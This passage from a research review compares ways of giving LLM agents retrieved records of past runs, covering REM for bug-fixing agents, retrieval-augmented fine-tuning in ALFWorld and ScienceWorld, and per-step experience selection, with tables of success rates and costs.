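Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, tested a version of this idea for agents that fix bugs in large codebases. The agent starts with a document of about 270 tokens that describes where a related bug was, what caused it, and how an earlier agent fixed it and checked the fix. The program adds the detailed record of the earlier agent's edits to the prompt only after the new agent fails a test, and removes it after one turn so that it doesn't steer the rest of the run.

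Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 99 bugs three times under each of the conditions below. The cost is in tokens per bug, weighted by price.

| Past experience in the prompt | Bugs fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 452,000 |
| Short document only | 26.9% | 374,000 |
| Document, plus the record from the first edit | 25.3% | 423,000 |
| Document, plus the record after a failed test, then kept | 24.9% | 353,000 |
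| Document, plus the record after a failed test, then removed (REM) | 27.6% | 374,000 |

The agent with REM cost 17% less than the agent without memory and fixed slightly more bugs. Of 297 paired attempts, only the agent with REM succeeded in 20, and only the agent without memory succeeded in 12. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.22). The evidence for the cost saving is stronger, since each of the three rounds with REM cost less than any of the three without memory.

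The short document alone saved just as much and fixed nearly as many bugs, so showing the detailed record later added little benefit. Showing the record from the first edit, or leaving it in the prompt, gave lower success rates, so the delay may have prevented some harm. None of those differences is statistically significant either.

How the team wrote up a past run seems to have mattered more than choosing the right one. The benchmark identifies a related past run for each bug. Given the full transcript, the agent fixed 24.2% of bugs, no better than without memory, and the cost rose by 70%. An ordinary summary of the same run didn't help either (23.2%). The team tried each of these conditions only once.

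The short document also hurt the two strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 47.5% of the bugs without memory and 39.4% with the document, while Sonnet 5 fell from 52.5% to 50.5%. The three weaker models gained between 1 and 4 points. These figures come from one round per model, but Opus 4.8's drop of eight bugs is larger than the variation between Sonnet 4.5's three rounds without memory, which differed by at most three bugs. Opus 4.8 still lost five points when the document described the run that the benchmark had identified, so poor retrieval can't fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues suggest that the document displaces a model's own reasoning when the model would have found the bug unaided. Accurate past cases also lowered the strongest models' performance in the refund experiments.

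### Training with past runs in the prompt

Another remedy is to train the model to make better use of what the search returns. Ferraz and colleagues divided the task types in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld into two groups and trained small open models on only one group. A model trained to clean objects might then have to heat one. The store of past runs still included the task types left out of training. An expert program had produced those runs, and most of them were successful.

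The table shows success rates for Ministral 3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. With retrieval, the prompt contained two past runs that the program had chosen at the start of the task.

| Condition | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no retrieval | 8.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| No training, with retrieval | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
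| Fine-tuned, no retrieval | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuned, retrieval added afterwards | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Fine-tuned with retrieved runs | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the model almost perfect at familiar household tasks, but on unseen ones it did worse than the untrained model with retrieval. Adding past runs to the fine-tuned model's prompt nearly doubled its success on unseen tasks, and including them during training added another 21 points. Training with past runs therefore taught the model something about using them that carried over to new kinds of task.

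The three other models in the comparison solved between 73.8% and 91.8% of unseen household tasks after the same training. Gemma 3-4B improved most, from 3.3% with retrieval added afterwards to 73.8%, but it stayed at about 6% on unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

The comparison on unseen tasks gives retrieval an advantage, because the model without it had no access to any run of those tasks. A developer who has such runs could train on them directly. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 94.1% of ALFWorld test tasks without retrieval after ordinary fine-tuning on every kind of task. After training with retrieved runs of familiar tasks only, the same model solved about 87% of familiar and unseen tasks combined. However, training with retrieval lets the developer add runs of new tasks later without retraining, as with the robot controllers that learned to use retrieved demonstrations.

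### One search or a new search at every step

Ferraz and colleagues found that, for models given no further training, retrieving past runs once at the start worked about as well overall as searching again before every action, and was more reliable on unseen tasks. With four past runs in the prompt, Ministral solved 64.2% of household tasks with one search and 63.8% with repeated searches. Repeated searches raised its success on familiar tasks from 63.5% to 70.5% but lowered it on unseen tasks from 65.0% to 55.7%. They also lowered the success of a Qwen model built for long prompts from 82.0% to 60.7% on unseen tasks.

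Ferraz and colleagues attribute this to losing the runs that earlier actions relied on. In most tests where the store held only runs from the other group, repeated searches further lowered Ministral's success on unseen tasks. They also require more computation, because the model must reprocess the changed prompt at every step.

*Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026) is more favourable to choosing experience again at every step. Its agents operate apps for a particular user and can draw on records of that user's past actions. Existing retrieval methods helped mainly with the first decision, which app to open, and none improved the later actions by more than 14% over having no history. A new method, ExpActivator, improved them by 28% on average across the models tested.

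ExpActivator supplies one reference action at each step, which adds about 145 tokens to the prompt, whereas Ferraz and colleagues replaced whole runs. Replacing one short action probably disrupts an agent less than replacing several long runs, but neither study compared the two directly.

### Stores with few, unsuitable or failed runs

A store of expert runs may not cover every kind of task, so Ferraz and colleagues kept the trained models fixed and changed only what was in the store. The table gives Ministral's success on unseen tasks, averaged over three random seeds. "Added" means the model received retrieved runs only after training, and "trained" means its training prompts included them.

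| Store | ALFWorld, added | ALFWorld, trained | ScienceWorld, added | ScienceWorld, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of expert runs | 68.3% | 91.8% | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Five expert runs per kind of task | 50.8% | 83.6% | 22.9% | 54.7% |
| Runs by a larger language model | 65.6% | 90.2% | 33.9% | 38.0% |
| Expert runs of familiar tasks only | 29.5% | 41.5% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| First attempts at the same tasks | 31.1% | 60.7% | 6.2% | 4.7% |
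| Nothing | 31.1% | 30.6% | 14.6% | 3.1% |

Training greatly reduced the need for a large store of past runs. The model trained with retrieval solved 83.6% of unseen tasks with only 15 household runs, compared with 91.8% with 1,805. It also did nearly as well in ALFWorld with another language model's runs as with the expert's.

Even after training, the model needed runs of the right kind. In ALFWorld, replacing the full set of runs for unseen tasks with expert runs of familiar tasks halved the trained model's success, even though 97.5% of the familiar runs were successes, compared with 62.2% of the full set. Runs of the right kind were much more useful than nearly perfect runs of different tasks, even with many failures among them, at least when the prompt marked which runs had failed.

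In ScienceWorld, training with retrieval may have made the model dependent on it. When the store of past runs was empty, the model solved 3.1% of unseen tasks, compared with 14.6% for the model trained without retrieved runs. If a search fails or returns nothing, a system trained this way could do worse than an ordinary fine-tuned model, so a developer might keep the ordinary model as a fallback.

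All 61 first attempts at the unseen household tasks failed. Yet with those attempts in the store, the trained model solved 60.7% of the tasks, about twice as many as with an empty store. Ferraz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to revisit its mistakes. But the trained model solved 30.6% of these tasks with no store, so the failed attempts presumably came from its untrained version. Both attempts at a task also took place in the same rooms, so the stored ones may have helped simply by showing where things were.

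In ScienceWorld, adding all 64 first attempts to the full set of expert runs lowered the trained model's success rate from 47.9% to 29.7%. Only two of those attempts had succeeded, and 29 had received the lowest possible score. The failures came from the same tasks the model was attempting, so the search probably ranked them above more useful expert runs.
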